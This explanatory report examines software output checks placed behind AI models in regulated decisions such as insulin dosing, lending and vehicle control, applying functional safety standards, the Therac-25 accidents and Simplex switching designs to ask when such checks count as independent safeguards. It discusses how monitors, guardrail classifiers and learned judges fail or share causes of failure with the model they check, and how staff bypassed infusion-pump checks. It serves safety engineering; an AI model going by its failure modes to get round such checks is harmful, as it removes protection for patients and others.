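# Software checks on AI outputs as independent safeguards in regulated decisions

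## What is an output check, and when is it called a control?

An output check is software that examines an AI model's output before it takes effect, then passes it, limits it, marks it for a person to review or stops it. Organisations put such checks behind models that help to set drug doses, decide on loans or run industrial plant, and they often count the check among the safeguards that make the model acceptable to use. The appeal is practical, because a team can add a filter to a finished model without retraining it, update the filter separately and use the same one for many purposes (Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*). How much safety the filter adds is harder to establish and varies with the kind of check and the sector.

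A limit on insulin doses is a simple example of an output check. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a model on the records of 5,228 patients to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after a heart operation. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which is associated with infections and kidney injury, while too much can push it dangerously low. Suppose a hospital adopts the model and adds software that blocks any recommendation above ten units an hour. This rule is easy to write and test, and it would stop an error that turned four units into forty, but it doesn't check doses below that limit. Desman and colleagues also tried the model on records from other hospitals. In the tenth of cases where its recommendations differed most from what clinicians had done, the clinicians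 had given 6.7 units on average and the model proposed 1.6, at similar glucose levels. The rule would allow both doses, even though one was presumably much worse than the other.

The dose here is a regulated decision, meaning a decision or control action that a law or regulator subjects to requirements. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers software that recommends changes to insulin treatment, but not software meant for automated dosing. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, named "erroneous or extreme changes" in the recommended dose as a risk. It requires makers to keep dosing errors rare and to reduce the danger from those that remain to a clinically acceptable level. A ceiling on the dose is an obvious way to help meet these requirements, though the rule does not prescribe one.

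A check halts an output when it automatically stops the output from taking effect. It flags an output when it marks it for a person's attention, whether or not software holds the output back in the meantime. Products combine halting and flagging. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform for supervising AI systems. The platform has three settings: one only logs a violation, one warns and one blocks. However, it works on records of completed steps, and a block that arrives after a step has finished can at best hold back what comes next.

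Checks also differ in how they work. A deterministic check applies fixed rules or calculations and has no trained component, like the ten-unit ceiling. A learned check is itself a trained model. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime checks on AI agents, describes both toolkits in which developers write out a sequence of checks, such as NeMo Guardrails, and dedicated classifiers, such as Llama Guard. Some checks can be hard to classify. The same study describes GuardAgent, an AI agent that turns a safety request into program code to check what another agent does, so a model writes the check even though the code may be fixed once written.

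An output check becomes a control when somebody relies on it, for example by citing it as a reason to accept a model whose own reliability nobody has shown. The software is the same as before, but its failures now matter more. A control is independent if it still works when the system it checks has failed, whatever caused that failure. Safety standards set formal criteria for independence. In the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), equipment is independent if neither the operation or failure of other equipment, nor the effects of the event it must respond to, can impair its function.

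Hospitals relied on dose checks well before AI models began to recommend doses. "Smart" infusion pumps store a library of drugs with preset limits and compare the rate a nurse enters with the limit for that drug. *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, a warning to hospitals from the Joint Commission, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a worker who programs a pump outside the library and enters the wrong rate, seriously injuring the patient. The library's limit was sound, but the pump never applied it because the worker had bypassed the library. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) likewise traces frequent pump errors to staff who did not switch the checking system on and to serious alerts that were too easy to override. A check that can be bypassed should be credited only for the outputs that go through it.

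### Kinds of check

Checks can be ranked by how much their designers must know about the right answer. Physical limits require the least knowledge. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow rate. The valve is hardware rather than an output check, but it serves the same purpose. Its designer needs to know what flow would be dangerous, but not which flow would be best.

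An output check can consist of numerical bounds. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a deterministic layer after a learned insulin controller and tests the two together on ten simulated patients. The layer sets a maximum dose for each five-minute cycle and a maximum change from the previous dose. It replaces any proposed dose outside these bounds with the nearest permitted one, so it limits doses but does not halt them. In the run that the researchers audited, the layer changed every proposed dose, by 1.665 units on average.

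Every dose therefore stayed within bounds, but some simulated patients were still harmed. The worst-off fifth spent 11% of the time with glucose below the target range, and 37.4% when the researchers removed one sensor reading in twenty at random. All the patients had the same bounds, although people respond differently to insulin. Adolescents, who were more sensitive to it, did worse than adults. Frequent interventions in a log may be a sign that the safeguard is working, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they could equally come from bounds that are too tight or from a controller that makes poor proposals.

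Rule and consistency checks require more information because they compare the output with the circumstances. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of ways to monitor machine learning, separates rules about the pattern of a model's outputs from rules about the final action. In a self-driving car, a rule of the first kind flags an object that vanishes abruptly between two video frames, while a rule of the second kind keeps the car in its lane. For insulin, *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a module that takes the patient's current glucose level and trend into account before setting the dose. This improves on a fixed ceiling, because five units may suit a patient whose glucose is high and rising but endanger one whose glucose is falling.

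The designers of that module call it independent, but the IAEA definition shows that the word alone doesn't specify what the module is independent of. The module comes after the controller and can correct it. But if both take their glucose reading from one faulty sensor, the module will let the wrong dose through for the same reason that the controller proposed it. The ten-unit ceiling uses no reading, so that fault can't affect it. Across most of the scale, a check that gets closer to the right answer usually needs more of the information that the model uses, and any error in that information then affects both.

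Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check whether the model can be expected to answer a given input reliably, not whether its answer is right. Their designers must know where the model's answers can be trusted, which depends on its training data. NCC Group advises developers not to rely heavily on such detectors at present, because they have to draw on that same data and so are hard to vouch for in many of the same ways as the model. The group is also wary of confidence scores, which usually come from the component being checked, and would not treat them as probabilities. A modest detector may still be useful as a flag. *Smart thyroid-regulated drug delivery systems*, a review that proposes a hormone-dosing device, combines detection of unusual readings with dose ceilings that the algorithm cannot override.

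At the top of the scale, a second model judges the first, which works only if the judge has a fair grasp of what a good answer looks like. NCC Group accept that some AI behaviour may be too complex for anything except another AI system to monitor. Results for small judges are poor. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested four small language models as judges of regulatory compliance on 49 annotated cases. One agreed with the annotations 69.1% of the time and another only 51.5%, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The two models had about four and seven billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems, so we can infer little from these figures about what a strong judge could do. The results do show that the choice of judge, and even the order of its questions, can change the verdict.

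### Three claims a developer can make

A check's contribution depends on the argument it is meant to support. NCC Group distinguish three claims a developer can make about an AI component. The tolerance claim is that the AI can fail without causing a hazard, because the rest of the system can use even a wrong output safely. The prevention claim is that the AI could cause a hazard, but other components, whether software or people, prevent it. The trade-off claim is that the AI could cause a hazard but prevents or reduces more significant ones, so that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the usual test in British safety regulation. A real system will normally need different claims for different hazards.

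A numerical cap can support either of the first two claims, which are easy to confuse. Under the tolerance claim, the system continues to operate without checking whether an output is right, so the developer must show that *every* output the cap allows is safe, in every combination. NCC Group think this is feasible only for simple outputs or physically confined systems, such as a control setting within a narrow range or a robot shut in an area where it can do no damage. Insulin seems a poor candidate, because Zhang and colleagues' simulated patients received only permitted doses and still developed low blood sugar. A cap on insulin therefore belongs under the prevention claim, since it blocks some dangerous doses. The developer must then explain how the rest are caught and what happens to the patient after the software stops a dose.

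Even after a successful tolerance claim, the developer has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative. NCC Group remark that a random number generator behind the same cap would be just as safe.

The trade-off claim rests mainly on evidence about the model and about the care it replaces. Desman and colleagues cite a study in which only 15% of patients had acceptable glucose control on the first day after heart surgery. If ordinary care does that badly, a model that makes some mistakes could still leave patients better off. Their own study was retrospective, and they call for clinical trials before anyone draws that conclusion. An output check can reduce the harm that the model adds, but it can also reduce the benefit, because patients miss any good doses it blocks.

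### Checking without the right answer

None of these checks catches every wrong output. NCC Group's general explanation is that developers use trained models for tasks that nobody can specify completely, such as recognising a person in a photograph. If conventional software could work out the right behaviour for every input, developers would probably use it instead of a model. The people who write the check need a standard of correctness, but developers used a model because they lacked one.

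For an input *x*, let A(*x*) be the set of acceptable outputs and C(*x*) the set that the check passes. In a perfect check, C(*x*) equals A(*x*) for every *x*. For the ten-unit rule, C(*x*) is every dose from zero to ten, whoever the patient is. That range includes many doses that are wrong for a given patient, and it excludes the right dose for a patient who needs twelve units. A check's miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it halts or flags. If the hospital lowers the ceiling to three units, it will miss fewer overdoses but block more of the doses that patients need. NCC Group describe the same trade-off for AI systems in general, noting that tight limits make a system easier to monitor but remove some of the benefit of having AI in it.

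NCC Group themselves identify a gap in this argument. Testing whether a proposed output belongs to A(*x*) is sometimes far easier than finding a member of A(*x*). For example, engineers can run a conventional simulation of a component that an AI system has designed, or try out a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer replica of the plant. The model may then be worth using even if it fails most of the time, because the test rejects the failures. So the dilemma applies fully only where testing an answer is about as hard as finding one.

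An insulin dose is hard to check because its greatest effect comes about an hour after it is given under the skin, and nobody can try it on the patient first. Software can only predict the result, and the prediction may also be wrong. The controller that Zhang and colleagues built uses a learned model of the patient to predict glucose under each candidate dose, but low glucose still occurred.

A more modest option is to design a check for safety instead of correctness. Such a check can exclude lethal doses without identifying the best one. Most deterministic checks in engineering work this way, which is a good reason to have them, but it also limits what anyone may claim for them. A developer can say that the ten-unit rule prevents doses above ten units. Claiming that it prevents insulin overdoses would require a separate argument about every patient for whom eight units is too much.

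### Physical hazards and decisions about people

In all these examples a wrong output injures someone, and safety engineering has methods for such cases. Engineers list the ways a system can cause injury, work out which conditions lead to it, and set limits that keep the system out of those conditions. A limit may be crude, but there is a physical fact to base it on.

A loan refusal is different because "refuse" is one of the permitted answers, so no bound excludes it, and a refusal on improper grounds can look the same as a proper one. Burt and colleagues argue that guardrails in general have this limitation, since a decision may be unintentionally biased in its effect and contain nothing that a filter would catch. They work for a company that sells AI governance services and offer no measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on any. Bias of this sort often shows only when someone compares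 many decisions across groups of applicants, whereas an output check typically examines one decision at a time. The law may also entitle the applicant to reasons and a review, and a check that only passes or halts the refusal provides neither.

For some decisions, an output check can address one kind of error but miss another. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived legal requirements so that an AI program could handle prescription refills. A limit on drug and quantity partly addresses the danger that a wrong refill will poison a patient, but it won't detect a wrong refusal that leaves a patient without medicine.

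## What do safety standards demand of an independent safeguard?

Engineers who protect people from physical hazards work out how much risk a safeguard must remove before they choose one. Their discipline is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for it is IEC 61508, which IEC 61511 adapts for process plants such as refineries. These standards define harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan, so lenders can use the standards' reasoning but not their numbers.

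### From a hazard to a required risk reduction

Engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without the safeguard, then decide how often they could tolerate it. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the risk reduction factor that the safeguard must achieve. IEC (2022), in an overview of IEC 61508, gives the example of an accident that kills one person about every ten years. A safeguard with a risk reduction factor of 80 would reduce the frequency to about once in 800 years, but each accident would still kill one person.

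A complete requirement specifies what the safeguard must do and how reliably. In another example from the overview, a valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction factor of 150. A requirement that a filter "block unsafe recommendations" is vague about what the filter must do and includes no reliability target.

The standard groups risk reduction factors into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safeguard that acts on demand, meaning only when something has gone wrong, each level corresponds to a range for the probability that it fails when needed. The instrument maker PR electronics prints these ranges on a poster for engineers:

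| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability that the safeguard fails on demand. A factor of 80, which falls within SIL 1, therefore allows the safeguard to fail once in every 80 demands.

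IEC 61508 reserves these ranges for safeguards that face no more than one demand a year. It grades those that face more frequent demands, as many output checks would, by dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 insulin doses a day across a group of hospitals, and one in 10,000 is dangerously high. Its output check then faces a dangerous dose about every ten days. If the check misses one in ten, between three and four dangerous doses reach patients each year. SIL 1, the lowest grade, requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The check would fail roughly forty times more often than SIL 1 allows.

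Random hardware failures come from wear and decay, while systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification or a programming error, and recur whenever the same conditions do. Software doesn't wear out, so an output check's failures are mostly systematic. IEC's overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes made after the system entered service in 20%, and design and implementation in only 15%. The sample is small, but specification errors are a danger for output checks too. For example, if a hospital sets a ceiling of ten units for a patient who can't tolerate eight, the check will allow harmful doses even if its hardware works perfectly.

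A SIL therefore involves more than a failure rate. The *IEC61508 Guide* explains that higher levels require more rigorous engineering, and that any system that carries out a safety function is safety-related, whatever its technology. If a developer credits a check with preventing an injury, the standard's requirements for specification, design, testing and maintenance apply to it, even if the developer calls it a "guardrail".

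### Four criteria for a protection layer

Most plants have several safeguards against the same accident. Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether these are enough. They take one sequence of events, from a first failure to the harm, and multiply the frequency of the first failure by each safeguard's probability of failing. If a pump fails once in ten years and two safeguards each fail one time in ten, the accident should happen once in 1,000 years.

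Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities works only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Under LOPA, a safeguard therefore counts as a protection layer only if it is specific, independent, dependable and auditable. Ed Marszal, who runs the process safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for these standards since 1994, also includes security against tampering and control over changes.

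IEC 61511 doesn't govern hospitals, but its criteria are general enough to apply to the ten-unit ceiling for insulin doses. Suppose the hospital runs the ceiling check on the same server as the model, and both programs use the same patient and drug records. One team writes both programs and releases their updates together.

A safeguard is specific if it exists to prevent one hazardous event, even if that event has several possible causes. The dose ceiling is specific because it targets single doses above ten units. A general filter for unsafe recommendations would not be, since nobody could name the accident it prevents. The shared server does not make the ceiling less specific, and joint updates do so only if the team uses them to add unrelated functions. The shared team is a greater concern, because developers who know the model well may define the hazard as the errors they expect from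 it. Shared data would matter for a rule based on recorded glucose, which could miss a dose that is too large for the patient if the record is wrong.

The arrangement does worst on independence. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since revised, requires that when one system carries out both safety functions and ordinary ones, any hardware or software in it that could disrupt a safety function meet the same requirements as that function. The hospital would have to build the server to the standard required of the ceiling or move the ceiling to another machine. Otherwise the model could use up the server's memory and stop the ceiling from running when a bad dose came through.

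The same edition restricts shared sensors. When a device's failure would both upset the process and create a need for the safeguard, the safeguard may use that device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The ceiling uses no glucose readings, but it still needs the insulin's concentration. If the shared drug record lists the standard strength but the pump contains insulin five times as concentrated, the ceiling will allow a dose of ten units and the patient will receive fifty.

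A shared team can build the same misunderstanding into both programs, such as a misread dosing guideline. Joint updates breach independence more plainly. The 2003 edition explains that safety functions are adequately independent only if programming access to the ordinary software can't cause them to fail dangerously. Suppose an update changes the model's output from units to millilitres but leaves the ceiling at ten units. A 40-unit dose of standard insulin is then checked as 0.4 and passes.

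Designers need evidence that a safeguard works as often as they claim. If a check stops every one of 29 randomly chosen dangerous doses, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, because a check that missed one in ten would pass this test less than 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the developer needs it to stop all of 299 such doses. A team that tests its own check tends to choose errors it has already thought of, and test cases drawn from the shared records will contain the same mistakes as the records. The tests should also run on the server under a realistic load, since a check that times out may be of no use. Any update that could affect the check weakens the earlier evidence.

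For a safeguard to be auditable, somebody must be able to test it at intervals and inspect its records. An auditor might send the ceiling an excessive dose to confirm that the ceiling blocks it, without waiting for the model to make a mistake. If the only log is on the shared server, a crash could destroy the record of what the ceiling did. If the ceiling and the model are frequently updated together, the version the auditor tested may no longer be in use, and this may go unnoticed if nobody outside the team understands the ceiling. IEC 61511 also requires keys or passwords on bypass switches, so that nobody can turn a safeguard off without permission. Smart infusion pumps have often failed to protect patients because they lacked a similar control and staff could work outside the drug library.

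### The Therac-25 accidents

The standard example of lost independence is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in position before the beam came on. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent a dangerous combination of settings. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

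Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within a few seconds. The software missed part of the correction, so the machine delivered the beam with settings that didn't match each other.

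The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, involved a software check much like an output check. Before treatment, the program was supposed to confirm that a part of the machine was in the right position, but it skipped this check whenever a stored number was zero. The program added one to this number on each pass through the setup routine. The memory could hold only 256 values, so the number returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button when the number was zero, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on.

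Staff at a medical centre in Chicago later found that the Therac-20's software contained the error behind the Tyler accidents. On that machine, the error blew fuses but injured no one, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. AECL had reused software from earlier machines in the Therac-25, which lacked safeguards that had contributed to the software's good record. An organisation that replaces an old safeguard with an output check could make the same mistake, since a model may have a clean record because something downstream has been catching its errors.

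AECL had also left programming errors out of its safety analysis, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. The Therac-25 contained no AI, and one machine can't show how often software safeguards fail. But its control program and software checks ran on the same computer and were written largely by one programmer, so there was little reason to expect the checks to keep working when something else in the software went wrong.

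### The cap on ordinary control systems

IEC 61511 guards against unsupported figures of this kind by limiting the risk reduction that an operator can claim for a basic process control system, the ordinary computer system that keeps a plant in its normal range. IEC (2003) required the claimed risk reduction factor to be below 10. The current edition, as Marszal explains, also allows a factor of exactly 10. To claim more, the operator must build the system to the safety standard, which is why SIL 1 starts at that limit.

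Marszal still expects the operator to justify the factor of 10 with documentation, regular tests and evidence that the components are good enough to achieve it. By this reasoning, an output check that a team writes as ordinary software deserves a factor of 10 at most, just like the control system, however well it did in the developer's own tests.

Many checks will deserve less credit because they address only some of the unsafe outputs. Suppose a third of the dangerous insulin doses are above ten units. A ten-unit ceiling that never fails would stop that third, reducing the number of dangerous doses by a factor of only 1.5. To achieve a factor of 10, a check must stop nine in ten of all the dangerous doses. The developer could instead claim a high factor only for doses above ten units, but would then need other safeguards for the other dangerous doses.

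IEC 61511 limits how many checks on the same computer a developer can count as protection. The control system can have no more than two roles in any one accident sequence, so it can provide one protection layer if it caused the problem and two if something else did. Marszal illustrates the rule with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can overheat and burst when the flow drops. The control system may sound an alarm for the operator and may also turn down the flame. If a failed pump caused the low flow, both responses can count. If the control system's own flow controller caused it, only one can, and the automatic response is probably ruled out because it relies on the same flow sensor.

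If a developer adds five filters to the server that runs a model and claims that each reduces risk by a factor of 10, the combined claim is a 100,000-fold reduction. Under the process rule, the model's error is the initiating failure, so the five filters would count as one layer with a factor of 10. The rule allows that credit only if that layer is sufficiently separate from whatever made the model fail.

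The limit of two is a compromise, since strict independence would allow the control system only one role. Marszal defends it with fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. He finds that two layers sharing only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents them from reaching 1,000. The layers need separate sensors, input and output circuits, and final devices. A standby computer doesn't count as a second layer, because it takes over only if the system detects that the first has failed, and the two share components such as firmware. A second copy of an output check doesn't count either, because it will pass the same wrong doses as the first, though it may keep the service running when a server crashes.

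IEC (2003) also barred operators from assuming fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, for a control system not built to the safety standard. If one check cuts that rate by a factor of 10, the lowest accident rate the operator could defend is one in about 114 years. If the plant can tolerate only one in 10,000 years, other safeguards must cut the rate by a further factor of almost 90. This limit may understate the reliability of an excellent model or check, but the operator can always avoid it by doing the engineering the standard requires.

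### Splitting a requirement between two elements

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Parts without a safety requirement need only ordinary quality management (QM). If two elements can each satisfy a requirement on their own, the standard lets engineers develop them to lower grades than a single element would need. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, into one at C and one at A, or into one at D and one at QM.

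The split between D and QM is useful to anyone who wants to use a model that can't meet a safety standard. The model does the complicated work under ordinary quality management, and a simple check meets the whole safety requirement. ISO 26262 recommends giving the higher grade to the safety mechanism in such a pair, since it is generally smaller and simpler than the function it protects. Unlike IEC 61511, this scheme has no cap of 10, but the check needs the full rigour of ASIL D, so a hastily written filter wouldn't qualify.

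The lower grades are justified only because both elements must fail before anyone is hurt. If one cause can disable both, the car still has the original risk, but its elements were built to a lower standard. ISO 26262 therefore requires the two elements to be independent. Independence requires freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element can't spread to the other and violate a safety requirement. It also requires that no common cause can make both elements fail and violate a safety requirement. Engineers look for both problems in an analysis of dependent failures.

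Suppose a learned program estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery, and a fixed voltage limit stops charging before the battery overheats. The estimator might interfere with the limit by overwriting its memory, taking up all the processor time or sending it a corrupted message. Engineers can prevent this with protected memory, guaranteed processor time and checks on messages. These measures don't help if both programs rely on the same faulty voltage sensor, which can make both wrong without either disturbing the other. Developers who isolate an output check in its own software container prevent much of the interference, but they still have to look for common causes of failure.

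Running the same program twice doesn't normally justify a lower grade either. ISO 26262 warns that duplicate hardware or software generally lacks the necessary independence from systematic failures, because both copies contain the same mistakes. The standard lists shared resources, shared input information, identical components and a common development process among the things that can link two elements.

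Even a thorough analysis of faults may miss the most likely way for a learned component to fail. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors such as cameras. A camera system may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in fog. A check that relies on the same camera may miss the pedestrian too, although neither the system nor the check has a fault. Car makers can now use ISO/PAS 8800 with these two standards. It assigns safety requirements to the AI system within the ISO 26262 development process.

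### Conventional safeguards for AI-controlled equipment

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the closest thing to general guidance on output checks for AI. It covers AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for developing them, and safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment. A technical report describes methods but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

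The report classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. Deep learning models will usually fall into Class II, where existing standards aren't sufficient but engineers can fill the gap with additional methods, or Class III, where no adequate methods were known when the report came out.

If designers separate an AI system from the safety function so that the AI has no effect on it, the report places the AI at Usage Level D. Existing safety standards then apply, even if the model belongs to Class III. This is the best case for a conventional output check, because engineers can judge the check by familiar methods without understanding the model.

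An AI system outside the safety function may still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. TR 5469 assigns such a system to Usage Level C, where there are again no adequate methods for a Class III model. The insulin model seems to belong here, since its mistakes determine how often the ceiling is needed. So a conventional check doesn't automatically excuse developers from examining the model. They need at least a credible estimate of how often the model will cause the check to act.

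A learned check is harder to accept. If it halts outputs automatically as part of the safety function, it falls under the most demanding usage level, A1, and again a Class III model has no accepted route. Developers may still use one as an extra safeguard. TR 5469 places AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction at Level C, if its failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A hospital could therefore add a learned detector of strange doses alongside its dose ceiling, as long as the safety argument holds without the detector.

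TR 5469 describes several designs. In one, a monitor detects possible failures and switches to a simpler backup. The monitor may use AI, but the developer must then consider how independent it is of the main system. In another, often called a safety cage, a supervisor keeps the AI's actions within safe limits. A third combines several models by voting or averaging. For this design, the report recommends diversity as well as redundancy, with different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware.

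Like any tight cap, a strict safety cage gives up some of the AI's benefit. Limits on single outputs also usually work poorly for systems that respond slowly, because the danger depends on what has already happened. For example, several permitted doses in a row can leave too much insulin in the body. For such systems, TR 5469 points to barrier functions, a method from control theory. Engineers define a region of safe states and calculate which actions are certain to keep the system inside it, even under a stated worst case. A barrier for insulin would have to track recent doses and predict the patient's response, so it would be less independent of patient data than the ceiling is.

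A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the notice of the original proposal from the British standards body BSI, says existing functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The project began as a single document and now has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, and Part 2 offers guidance. Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and companies are to apply it together with the existing safety standards, according to the German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

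Part 3 contains examples of application. ISO/IEC still listed it as a committee draft when voting and comments closed in April 2026, so its text could change. Organisations can use the drafts to prepare, but they shouldn't present them as settled rules.

How strictly to regulate checks that fall under the cap of 10 is still an open question in this work. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that some people would regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 only lightly. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and is involved in the standards work, is wary of this because developers may feed data into a system and celebrate when it works well. He would require managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept is valid, and he reported in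 October 2025 that the group was moving in that direction. If the group adopts these requirements, a team will have to meet all three to get credit for even a modest output check.

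## How does a check stop an output, and what takes its place?

When a check rejects an output, something must still be decided for the patient, vehicle or applicant. If the ten-unit ceiling blocks an insulin dose of forty units that should have been four, the software could reduce the dose to ten units, give no insulin, or use the hospital's ordinary insulin protocol. Only the protocol is likely to give a dose of about four units.

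### Clamping, tripping and switching

Clamping moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, as Zhang and colleagues' dose bounds did. Given a proposed value *u*, a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*, the software sends on max(*L*, min(*H*, *u*)). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, also describes smooth versions that bend the value gradually towards the limit.

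A clamp acts immediately, without interrupting the process, but the limit it substitutes isn't an estimate of the right answer. In the example, it would give the patient ten units, two and a half times the correct dose. Clamping makes sense when a value is slightly too high because the model is imprecise, but a value four times the limit probably means something has broken, and there is little reason to trust a dose derived from it.

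When the software detects that a limit has been crossed, it trips, cutting off the model's commands and sending the system into a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot occur. The system normally stays there until somebody has found the cause. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If an aircraft crosses a virtual fence, the software ends the flight. The operator may lose the aircraft, but this protects people on the ground, whereas ending a flight over a town could kill someone. For the insulin patient, a dose of zero rules out an overdose that hour, but it doesn't stay safe for long because the patient's glucose may climb.

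Switching transfers control to a fallback, meaning a simpler system, procedure or person. Hobbs and colleagues recount a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller here was a person, but the method would be the same if a learned model had been flying.

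### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design for switching is the Simplex architecture, which researchers proposed in the late 1990s. Lui Sha, one of those researchers, later summed it up as using simplicity to control complexity. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a design with three parts. A complex controller does the normal work, and nobody has to verify it, so it can be a learned model. A safety controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and selects which controller's command to use.

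The hard part is switching early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A check that waits for a violation would switch to the brakes too late.

Let *S* be the set of admissible states, those that violate no safety condition. The recoverable set *R* lies within *S*, and if the safety controller takes over anywhere in *R*, the system stays in *R* from then on. The decision module allows a command only if the system would remain in *S* throughout the next control period and end that period in *R*. Otherwise the safety controller takes over. A system that starts in *R* will therefore be in *R* at the end of every control period, whether it follows the model's command or the safety controller's.

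For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of the distance *d* in metres and the speed *v* in metres per second. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, so *R* contains every state in which *d* is greater than *v*²/16. The decision module runs every half second.

When the car is 40 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, the model proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second. Half a second later, the car would be 29.75 metres away at 21 metres per second and would need 27.6 metres to stop, so the decision module allows this. The model then proposes to keep accelerating for another half second, which would put the car 19 metres away at 22 metres per second, when it would need 30.25 metres to stop. The decision module blocks this and brakes instead, and the car stops about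 two metres short of the obstacle.

A check that looked only at the current state would have allowed the second command too, since the car could still stop at that moment. Half a second later, the car could no longer have stopped in time and would have hit the obstacle at about 48 kilometres per hour.

The guarantee also depends on having the right figures for the brakes. If they take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4.2 metres before it starts to slow, and hits the obstacle at about 20 kilometres per hour. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car by only 5 metres per second each second, it would need 44 metres to stop. *R* therefore depends on the fallback as much as on the hazard. If a team overestimates its fallback, the system will switch to it too late, even if the software has no errors.

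*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut. Engineers shrink *R* by the most the state could change in one period, and the decision module switches as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. If the car never exceeds 22 metres per second, its spare stopping distance can shrink by at most 13.75 metres in half a second, so the decision module would brake whenever less than that remained. This needs less calculation, but the car will sometimes brake hard when the model was already slowing it down.

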